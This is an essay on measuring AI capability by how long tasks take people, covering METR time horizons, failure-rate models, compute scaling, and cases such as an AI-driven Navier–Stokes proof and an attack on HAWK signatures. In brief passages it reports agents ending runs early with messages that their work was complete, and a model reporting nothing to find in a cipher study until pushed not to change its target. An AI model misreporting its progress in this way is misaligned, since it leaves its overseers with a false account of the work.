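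The two successful tests are good evidence that the relation extends to other software and security work. They don't justify using the line for new kinds of task, because the line assumes that tasks harder for machines take people longer. In METR's document search, scrambling the file names more than doubled people's time, but o1 succeeded more often. If other systems did the same, the method would rate the scrambled version as easier and predict a shorter human time. Liu and colleagues also estimated times for a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, but had no measured times to compare. Those estimates express machine difficulty in minutes, and they can't show how long the work takes a person until somebody times people on the same tasks.

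## Whether each tenfold step is equally large

Going from one minute to ten adds nine minutes of work, while going from one month to ten adds nine months, about ten thousand times as much. The two steps are the same size on a logarithmic scale, which makes sense for forecasting only if they also increase the difficulty for machines by about the same amount.

METR's time horizons can't show whether the steps are equally large, because METR assumes that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same difficulty. Anyone who relies on equal steps needs either a reason to expect them or a test that could detect unequal ones.

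### Two arguments for logarithms

Long tasks usually consist of several shorter ones. A thesis might contain five studies, each study five experiments, and each experiment five days of lab work. A day's work, an experiment, a study and the thesis then take 1, 5, 25 and 125 working days. Most people asked to rate their complexity would probably count the levels and answer 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their ratings would rise with the logarithm of the working time.

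This explains why the scale feels natural. It suggests that the steps are equally large for machines only if each level adds the same amount of difficulty. Each level mostly adds the work of choosing the parts and fitting them together. Planning five experiments may be much like planning five days. But someone who plans five studies also has to decide which questions deserve weeks of work, and may not find out for months whether the choice was right. A clerk who copies five ledgers instead of one also moves up a level but has nothing new to plan.

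The other argument comes from search. Suppose a safe has a row of on-off switches, only one combination opens it, and a burglar tries one combination per second. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, which take at most about 17 minutes to try. Twenty switches have about a million, which take up to about 12 days. Each extra switch doubles the time, so the logarithm of the time is proportional to the number of switch settings the burglar has to find. A tenfold increase in time corresponds to about 3.3 more switches, whatever the starting time.

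Computer scientists call the information in one such yes-or-no choice a bit. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that the same reasoning applies to any problem whose answers a solver can check reliably, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker. One could try every possible proof without studying mathematics, but the time needed would grow exponentially with the length of the proof.

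The computer scientist Leonid Levin built a measure of complexity on this idea in the 1970s. Some solutions are short to write down but slow to carry out, so his measure counts both:

$$Kt = \min_p \left( L(p) + \log_2 s(p) \right)$$

Here *p* is any program that produces the solution, *L* is its length in bits, and *s* is the number of steps it runs for. Adding one bit to the program counts as much as doubling its running time.

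Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, describes the search procedure behind the formula. In phase *i*, a computer runs every program of up to *i* bits, giving a program of *L* bits at most 2^(*i* − *L*) steps, so each extra bit halves the time a program gets. If the right program has 20 bits and takes 1,024 steps to run and check, the formula gives 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30, and the search finds the program in fewer than 2³¹ steps, or about two billion. Hernández-Orallo proposes measuring a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find and verify an acceptable method.

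But people rarely search blindly. Achille and Soatto prove that experience can double an ideal solver's speed for each bit of information it shares with the solution. If a solution has 30 bits and experience supplies 20 of them, the solver needs about a thousand tries instead of a billion. Human time therefore depends on how many bits people don't already know, and a machine with different training may lack a different number of them.

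| | Bits in the solution | Known to people | Tries for people | Known to the machine | Tries for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30 | 20 | 1,024 | 25 | 32 |
| Problem B | 40 | 20 | about a million | 35 | 32 |

In this invented example, problem B takes people a thousand times as long as problem A, but the two are equally hard for the machine. The theorem also requires a reliable way to check answers. Researchers often have to work out what would count as a good answer while they look for one, a case that Achille and Soatto leave aside.

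The argument from search doesn't cover routine work such as copying a ledger, because the clerk has no extra bits to discover in a longer ledger. If every entry carries the same small risk of a slip, the expected number of slips grows in proportion to working time rather than to its logarithm.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked out what would follow if AI systems failed in the same way as the clerk. In his model, a system has the same chance of failing during each minute of human time, however far it has already got. Its probability of success on a task of length *t* is

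$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same law, so Ord calls the horizon the system's half-life.

If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is why a system that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 50% chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both. The failure rate would be constant if any single mistake ruined the result, as in the earlier example of one-minute steps.

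For a system with a one-hour horizon, METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives a 12% chance of success on a ten-hour task. A constant failure rate would give about 0.1% (2⁻¹⁰), because the system would have to survive ten half-lives in a row. On short tasks, the constant rate is more optimistic. A user who wants an 80% success rate has to choose tasks of about 12 minutes under the logistic curve, a fifth of the horizon, but about 19 minutes under the constant rate, nearly a third of the horizon.

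METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell between these predictions, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six AI systems and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well overall as METR's curve, better for some systems and worse for others. He preferred his own because it has one adjustable number instead of two.

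The choice of curve affects what forecasters can learn from failures. If a system with a one-hour horizon attempts 20 unrelated ten-hour tasks, the chance that it fails all of them is 8% under the logistic curve and 98% under the constant rate. If Ord's model is right, failing all the long tasks is weak evidence that they are far out of reach.

For a single system, ordinary hours are the natural unit, because at a constant failure rate each extra hour lowers the chance of success by the same factor. Equal ratios are the natural steps for comparing systems, because developers have to cut the failure rate to about a tenth to make the horizon ten times as long, whatever its starting length.

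| 50% time horizon | Chance of failure per minute of human time |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 in 2 |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 15 |
| 1 month | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10 months | 1 in 144,000 |

Ord noticed that if the failure rate halved every seven months, this would explain why METR had found both the 50% and the 80% horizon doubling about every seven months. The last step in the table may still take more effort than the first. Early improvements may come from fixing a few common blunders, while later ones have to remove many rare mistakes that developers seldom see. Hamilton (2026) points out that in many other fields the step from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability is a huge jump.

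### A failure rate that seems to fall

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Hamilton had changed his mind by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when the risk of failure changes with age. In terms of the 50% horizon, the formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

If *κ* is 1, the model is the same as Ord's original. If *κ* is below 1, the failure rate declines during the task, so a system that hasn't failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI system, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors.

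The next table compares the three curves for a one-hour horizon, with *κ* set to 0.6, which Ord considers typical of AI systems.

| | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Constant rate | Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 6-minute task | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 12% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 1.8% | Practically 0 | 0.002% |
| 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
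| 99% horizon | 18 seconds | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

With a value of 0.37, people with the same one-hour horizon would complete 20% of the ten-hour tasks. Hamilton suggests that people may be better at correcting their errors. If so, a person and an AI system could have the same horizon, but the next tenfold step would be much larger for the AI system because its success rate would fall further.

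METR's data can't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton compared the two curves for 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven of them. The curves diverge mainly at the ends, where there are few results. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter with the Weibull curve than with the logistic curve. (The rounded values in the table give a factor of about six.) Hamilton estimates that detecting the difference at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

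METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares the usual curve with eleven alternatives. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest system METR had tested by then, reasonable modelling choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. These differences are small compared with a tenfold step, but they apply only to the task lengths METR had tested.

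As a test, METR also counted Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes and refitted the logistic curve. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The curve has a single slope parameter for tasks of all lengths, so removing the failures on short tasks made it steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

### Mixed tasks and longer tasks

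Even a curve that fits perfectly can't show that failure rates decline within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are harder, with a half-life of 20 minutes, the other half are easier, with a half-life of ten hours, and the failure rate within each type is constant.

| Length of task | Success on the harder type | Success on the easier type | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.5% | 93% | 53% |
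| 2 hours | 1.6% | 87% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 81% | 41% |

Overall success drops by 47% over the first hour, then by 16% of what remains over the second and 8% of what remains over the third. The failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier type. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a suitable mix of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can reproduce any logistic curve whose slope per doubling is at most 0.69, and METR's average is 0.6. Such a mix can also reproduce any Weibull curve with *κ* no greater than 1, which includes all of Hamilton's. Tasks whose failure rates rise as the work goes on could produce the same curves. The evidence that persuaded Ord to revise his model is therefore compatible with a constant rate, although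 it doesn't show that the rate is constant.

Zhao used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to test whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same type. The two short successes are less likely than the long one if the rate falls, and more likely if it rises. In the main analyses, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any system, and found signs of a rising rate for several leading systems. However, in METR's larger collection, the signs of a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading systems when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

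This test assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which every step uses the previous result. The small language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times each. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but got those same 24 steps right in only 573 runs when the chain continued to 48 steps.

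A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had the same trouble with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions caused most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to about its level on short chains.

If other work behaves like this, the argument from nested tasks needs correcting. A study inside a thesis could be harder than the same study on its own, because the student has more to keep track of. Each step up the scale would then add more difficulty than we would expect from the parts alone. But this evidence comes from two fairly small models doing artificial calculations, and Zhao leaves open whether longer tasks of METR's kind are also harder from the start.

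### A scale that can bend

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They used METR's results, covering all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, to estimate how much each increase adds.

Like Liu and colleagues, they used item-response theory. The log-odds of success depend on the ability *a* of AI system *j* and the difficulty *d* of task *i*:

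$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - b\,d_i$$

The constant *b* is the same for all systems. METR had already found that a single slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each system.

They then related the difficulty of each task to its human time *t*:

$$d_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \text{deviation}_i$$

The function *f* converts human time into machine difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian required only that it be smooth and never decrease. If *f* is a straight line in the logarithm of human time, equal ratios of time add equal difficulty, as METR assumes. A tenfold step adds less difficulty where *f* is flatter and more where it is steeper. The deviation allows a task, or a family of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests.

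When a system attempts the same task several times, the results tend to agree. Under METR's usual assumptions, all the runs should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on eight tasks, so Nguyen and Fithian also gave repeated runs less weight.

To test whether the bend was real, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four, and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

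The function *f* was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this stretch still differ in difficulty, but the time humans take on them does little to predict which ones a machine will fail.

#### From 3 minutes to 30, and from 30 minutes to 5 hours

Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours both multiply the horizon by ten, but the second step takes a much larger gain in ability. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a machine than a 3-minute one, so a system that can do half of the 3-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do half of the 30-minute tasks. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours, difficulty rises steadily with task length.

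As a hypothetical example, suppose that the log-odds of success fall by 0.4 between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 between 30 minutes and 5 hours. If a new system raises the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, success on 3-minute tasks rises from 50% to 60%. If a later system raises the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours, success on 30-minute tasks rises from 50% to 88%. The two advances look the same size on a logarithmic plot of time horizons, but a user would hardly notice the first.

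Nguyen and Fithian don't explain why the curve is flat there, but errors in the human times may contribute. On short tasks, METR's contractors spent so much of their time reading instructions that two tasks with similar amounts of real work could have quite different times. The steeper rise just before the flat stretch may be partly due to the change of format at about one minute.

The bend moves the horizons of some older systems outside METR's margins of error, but it barely changes METR's overall picture of progress. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the systems' abilities instead of their horizons, and rescaled them to fit the same axis, they got almost exactly METR's original plot. Their explanation is that a system's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, and the straight line was close enough to correct for the collection as a whole. METR's plot may therefore be a good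 record of ability whose time labels are misleading, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

On the 2023 scale, the flat stretch would cover 1.2 of the two orders of magnitude between a school exercise and an olympiad problem. If mathematics had the same curve, that hundredfold step would be fairly small for machines, contrary to Christiano's view. But the curve describes software tasks, and the curve for mathematics could well be steep at the task lengths where the software curve is flat.

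#### Beyond a day

METR's longest task takes about 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes. A month of work is 10,000 minutes, so the whole step from one month to ten lies beyond the data. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the nearly straight line should continue for longer tasks, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that changes shape after the first day. Someone who fitted only straight lines would miss such a change.

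The evidence is already thin just below that limit, where most of the human times are estimates. When METR counted every task of more than eight hours as exactly eight hours, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by only 10 to 15%. The long horizons therefore don't depend on a few greatly overestimated times, but this result is not evidence about tasks that take a month.

The shape of the curve will also depend on which long tasks people choose to write. Moving an old program to a new programming language may take a month but consist of hundreds of changes much like those in a one-day task, so difficulty might hardly rise between a day and a month. A month-long search for a new algorithm may depend on one idea that no one-day task requires. Both would count as 10,000-minute tasks, and the curve would look very different depending on which kind made up most of the collection.

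## Whether more working time can make up for less ability

A task that takes a person a month may take an AI system much less time. In the pilot of *Buildrix* (2026), a test of AI systems on building engineering, engineers reported working 8 to 160 hours on each of eight tasks. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools, took nine minutes per attempt on average, and 79% of the attempts succeeded.

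Human time is easy to confuse with running time and total machine work. Running time is how long one copy of an AI system works on a task, and total machine work is the combined running time of all the copies. If 50 copies each work for two hours on a job that takes a person a working week, the human time is 40 hours, the running time is 2 hours and the total machine work is 100 hours.

According to METR, agents are fast on the tasks they complete largely because they write code in one go and look up fewer things. On tasks they fail, their speed matters only if more running time or more copies would let them succeed. If more time or copies always worked, a system that had mastered the olympiad could do transformative research, which is three orders of magnitude higher on the 2023 scale, by working a thousand times as long.

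### One month, 100 months and 10,000 months

*COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* is a LessWrong post about language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether more time can make up for less ability. One thought that if an expert solves a difficult problem in a month, a less capable person who has failed for 20 years is unlikely to succeed in 40. Someone replied that doubling the time is too small a step to test a logarithmic scale, and that the question was whether a person who fails in 100 months could succeed in 10,000.

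Nobody can try this with a person, since 10,000 months is 833 years, but a machine could come closer. The first commenter assumed that a large language model writes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, and that a person thinks at about one token per second for eight hours a day, or roughly a million tokens a month. Running 24 hours a day, the model would be 300 times as fast as the person, and would get through 100 months of human reasoning in ten days and 10,000 months in under three years. The other side of the debate doubted that tokens are a sensible measure of human thought, but had no better one.

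The case for a ceiling is that some problems can't be broken down into easier ones. The first commenter argued that if a weaker solver could solve a problem in many small steps, it wasn't so difficult after all. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, couldn't solve AIME questions with any amount of extra computation. Thurstone's definition of ability also implies a ceiling, because it refers to what a person can do in infinite time.

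However, researchers have often found that a smaller model with more computation per problem can match a larger one, for instance in games, programming and mathematics. Human experience may also mislead us, because people who persist with a problem for decades tend to be unusually able, so it is hard to isolate the effect of persistence. The reply added that two hours of good thinking is within three orders of magnitude of a whole career, so people have explored only a small part of the range of possible working times. The gap is larger than that, because a career of 80,000 hours is 40,000 times as long as two hours, or 4.6 orders of magnitude, although hardly anyone spends a whole career on one problem.

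Whether more time helps depends on what the weaker solver lacks. Suppose an expert knows which approach to take and needs a month to carry it out. A novice who could carry it out just as well, but sees 10,000 equally promising approaches, will succeed after 5,000 months on average and 10,000 at most. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the novice is missing about 13 bits of information. But if the solution needs a concept that the novice would never form, or if the novice can't tell a correct proof from a flawed one, extra months won't help.

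A long period of failure may be only weak evidence of which case applies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the novice can solve the problem at all. If she can, she has a constant chance of success each month and needs 1,000 months to have a 50% chance of solving it. After 100 months of failure, the probability that she can solve it has fallen only from 50% to 48%. If she needed only 50 months for a 50% chance, it would have fallen to 20%.

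The novice may also learn as she works, and a hundred months is enough for a degree and a doctorate, after which she is no longer less capable. METR's convention leaves such training out of human time, so her 100 months can't be compared directly with the expert's one month, which doesn't include the expert's training. A language model normally doesn't change its parameters while it works on a task, so whatever it learns has to fit into its notes and the text it can still read.

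### What agents gain from longer runs

RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from 2024, compared people and AI agents at time budgets from 2 to 32 hours. The agents did better on short budgets, but people gained more from extra time and overtook them. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when people and agents tried to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. OpenAI's o1 started ahead, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour of a 36-hour run, and people were ahead after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

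This pattern suggests a different way to compare people and machines. METR (2026), in a review of measures of AI ability, defines the expenditure horizon as the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget:

$$x^{*} = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

where *s* is the score that the agent (*A*) or the human (*H*) reaches after spending *x*. METR's reviewer thought in July 2026 that agents' scores still flattened sooner than people's on most tasks, but that this could change. One has to be careful with METR's own chart of time horizon against cost, on which, as Ord describes it, the human line climbs steadily while every agent levels off. The human line is nearly straight by construction, because human time defines the vertical axis and an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task.

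#### A curve with a fitted ceiling

The most extensive measurements of longer runs come from ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), which has 134 tasks with an average of 57 hours of recorded human expert effort. Five AI models worked on each task for at least 12 hours and could submit work for scoring along the way. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of running time:

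$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

*S*max is the ceiling, *t*mid is the time the model takes to reach half of it, and *β* determines how steeply the score rises. With a *t*mid of two hours and a *β* of 1, for example, a model reaches 33% of its ceiling after one hour, 86% after 12 hours and 97% after 72.

This looks like good evidence for a ceiling. The same kind of curve fitted 72-hour runs on 18 of the tasks, and a straight line in the logarithm of time, which has no ceiling, had almost twice the error, though it also had one fewer adjustable parameter. But the curve describes an average, and on individual tasks some models made no progress for hours and then had a sudden breakthrough, as the optimists in the LessWrong debate would expect.

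Progress also shows little sign of levelling off in the first 12 hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% to 43% of the EdgeBench models' progress between hours 2 and 12 came after hour 6. If every doubling of time brought the same gain, the share would be 39%.

Other tests found earlier plateaus. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents doing AI research typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent much of the remaining budget on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. *AREX-2* (2026) gave three agents five hours for each of 188 programming problems.

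| Agent | Score after 1 hour | Score after 2 hours | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREX-2 | 54.4 | 65.9 | 70.7, still rising |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not given | 44.7 | 44.7, no gain after 2 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not given | Not given | 39.1, no gain after 3 hours |

Neither DeepSeek model scored as high after five hours as AREX-2 did after one, so more time didn't make up for the difference in ability, at least over this range. AREX-2 also got more out of a long run, gaining 2.2 points in its fifth hour alone.

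#### Agents that stop early

Part of the flattening occurs because many agents stop before their time is up, not because they have reached a ceiling. Zheng and colleagues examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent ended 66% of the runs itself, typically after about a third of the budget, and usually with a message that the work was complete. Other runs of the same model that had similar scores at that point but kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100. Early stopping accounted for 28% of the late flattening of the average score, and slower progress by agents still working accounted for the rest.

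*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a more extreme case. An agent considered six approaches to a research question and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never revised its approach again, so it would be wrong to call this a failure after 124 hours of trying.

#### Larger token budgets

A token budget can also run out while an agent is still making progress. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit on short computer-security challenges from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The 80% time horizon of leading systems rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and newer models gained more than older ones.

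Some of that gain comes from letting agents finish work they are already able to do, rather than making up for less ability. AISI found that a task that takes people ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful run that uses the fewest. A low token limit can therefore stop an agent partway through a task it could have completed. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* likewise distinguishes between using more computation because the task is larger and using more computation on a task of the same size, and only the second resembles giving the novice 10,000 months.

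On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak. Feedback in research is often weak, so these gains may not carry over to the top of the 2023 scale.

### Many copies in place of more hours

Running several copies of a model can achieve more than running one copy for longer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave a small language model, Qwen3.8-27B, 12 tasks on which a program could score every attempt. On one task, doubling the running time from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working for 6 hours each and sharing their notes gained 5.4 points for the same total machine work. In EdgeBench,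 however, one continuous run did better than a series of independent fresh starts, so the best way to divide the hours probably depends on the model and the task.

Taking the best of many separate attempts has limits of its own. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* attempts is approximately

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 adds only about 1.3 standard deviations. Putting ten agents in a team with a shared forum raised the average by 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations, depending on the task, but larger teams weren't reliably better. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them.

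They also compared the small model with a much stronger one, GPT-5.6-sol, at equal cost. On a task that required writing a long computer-checked proof, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team of ten small agents. But for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the researchers could run eight teams, and the best team scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best GPT-5.6-sol agent. The small model won at equal cost on four of the eight tasks, so running more agents can sometimes make up for some lack of ability, though all eight tasks had an automatic scorer to pick out the best attempt.

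### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest known example of this approach is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speeds in finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents.

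Multiplying the two gives 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running at 8,760 hours a year. Other conversions of the same run give quite different answers, so this figure doesn't show that the problem had a human time of 100 years.

| What is converted | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 880,000 agent-hours | Agents run day and night | 100 years |
| 880,000 agent-hours | An agent-hour equals an hour of human work, at 2,000 hours a year | 440 working years |
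| 130 billion tokens of output | A person thinks a million tokens a month | About 11,000 years |
| 13 million tokens per agent | The same, for one agent | 13 months |
| $6.5 million | An hour of human work costs $100 | 32 working years |

The token rows use the rate from the LessWrong debate. The last row is based on Willison's calculation that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of those tokens. OpenAI's real costs may differ. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports only that executives spoke of "millions of dollars". The highest result in the table is about 10,000 times the lowest.

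Even 880,000 hours is probably too high for this group, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems after the effort had begun. The agents also worked in groups on different versions of the question, and some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth. A mathematician who already knew which version to attack wouldn't need to repeat the work on the others. Adding up the hours of 10,000 agents working in parallel also doesn't give the length of one train of thought, just as a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

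People also contributed. OpenAI's staff gave the Navier–Stokes agents the solution to a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had settled in an earlier run of about 50 hours. The staff also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and share them with the others. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that the AI used. The 880,000 hours do not include their years of work. Credit is disputed because the effort began after rumours about unpublished work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release.

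The run also does not test the 10,000-month question, which would require an expert known to need a month and a weaker solver that had already failed for a long time. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of its model during the run, so ability and total machine work increased together. The result does show that a machine can solve, in four days of running time, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 90 years. It is unknown whether a single agent could have found the proof in 100 years, and the small gains from longer sessions in Wang and colleagues' test give some reason to doubt it.

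### The attack on HAWK

A smaller case with fewer unknowns involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several cooperating agents running the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the agents knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

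At $100 an hour, the same money would pay a person for 1,000 hours, or half a working year. The two years of review don't show how long a person would need to find the attack either, because the reviewers had other work, nobody counted their hours, and they may never have tried this idea. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The right specialist might have found it in weeks, if she had thought to look.

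At one point, having a second copy of the agent mattered more than having extra hours. Two agents investigated the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found out how to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked. An agent working alone might have dropped the idea on the first day and spent the remaining time on something else.

Anthropic used the same model to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The early runs ended with the model reporting that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas and not to change the target. It then found the main idea in about three days. By the time it had refined the attack, it had written a billion tokens, which would be 83 years of human thought at a million tokens a month. Unlike the HAWK attack,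 the AES attack is far too slow to test by running it. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

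## How machines moved along the scale from 2023 to 2026

If human time tracks difficulty for machines, AI systems should reach the levels of the 2023 scale in order: school exercises, olympiad problems, practical research and development, typical research mathematics, transformative research and the hardest mathematics. They followed this order through olympiad problems. But in November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, Epoch AI published a test of six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

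### From GPT-3 to the olympiad

The former South Korean contestant who proposed the scale also placed OpenAI's language models on it, with GPT-3, from 2020, at 1 and GPT-4, then two months old, at 10. Another factor of ten would put GPT-5 at 100, level with the olympiad. The commenter was uncomfortable with this conclusion and gave a reason to doubt it. Models learn from text, and while there is plenty of text about problems at levels 1 and 10, people rarely write down the thinking that harder problems require. The commenter conceded that this might be an excuse.

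The conclusion held up well. The OpenAI and Google models that won gold in July 2025 each scored 35 out of 42, failing only on the sixth problem, which Chen rated hardest. All six problems have the same value on the 2023 scale, so nobody could have used it to predict which one the models would miss. OpenAI released GPT-5, a different model from its medal winner, in August 2025.

METR's estimates for software allow a second check.

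| Model | Rating on the 2023 scale | METR's 50% time horizon | Horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 9 seconds | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | About 4 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100, by extrapolation | 3 hours 34 minutes | 214 |

If the unit is one minute, every rating is within a factor of ten of METR's estimate, which is a good result for guesses made in a comment. But the rating for GPT-3 was too high and the extrapolation for GPT-5 was too low. METR's estimates grew about 27-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and more than 50-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so a factor of ten per generation was too low. The comparison is loose because METR tests models on software rather than mathematics, and the commenter did not specify how often a model must succeed to get a given rating.

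The shortage of written examples mattered less than the commenter feared. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits much of the progress in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It works well in these two fields because a computer can check the answers, so a model can practise on problems whose solutions nobody has written out. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was mainly in the same two fields, and warned that progress may not have sped up on work whose answers are harder to check.

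### Software tasks longer than a day

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly the record rose at the start of 2026. In January, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had already raised the record to about 12 hours.

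| Model | When the estimate appeared | 50% time horizon | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | 300 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 720 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 960 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | About 2,400 |

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes, but METR revised it on 3 March to correct a mistake in its curve-fitting. The revised estimate still had an uncertainty interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra wrote that she didn't take the specific number literally.

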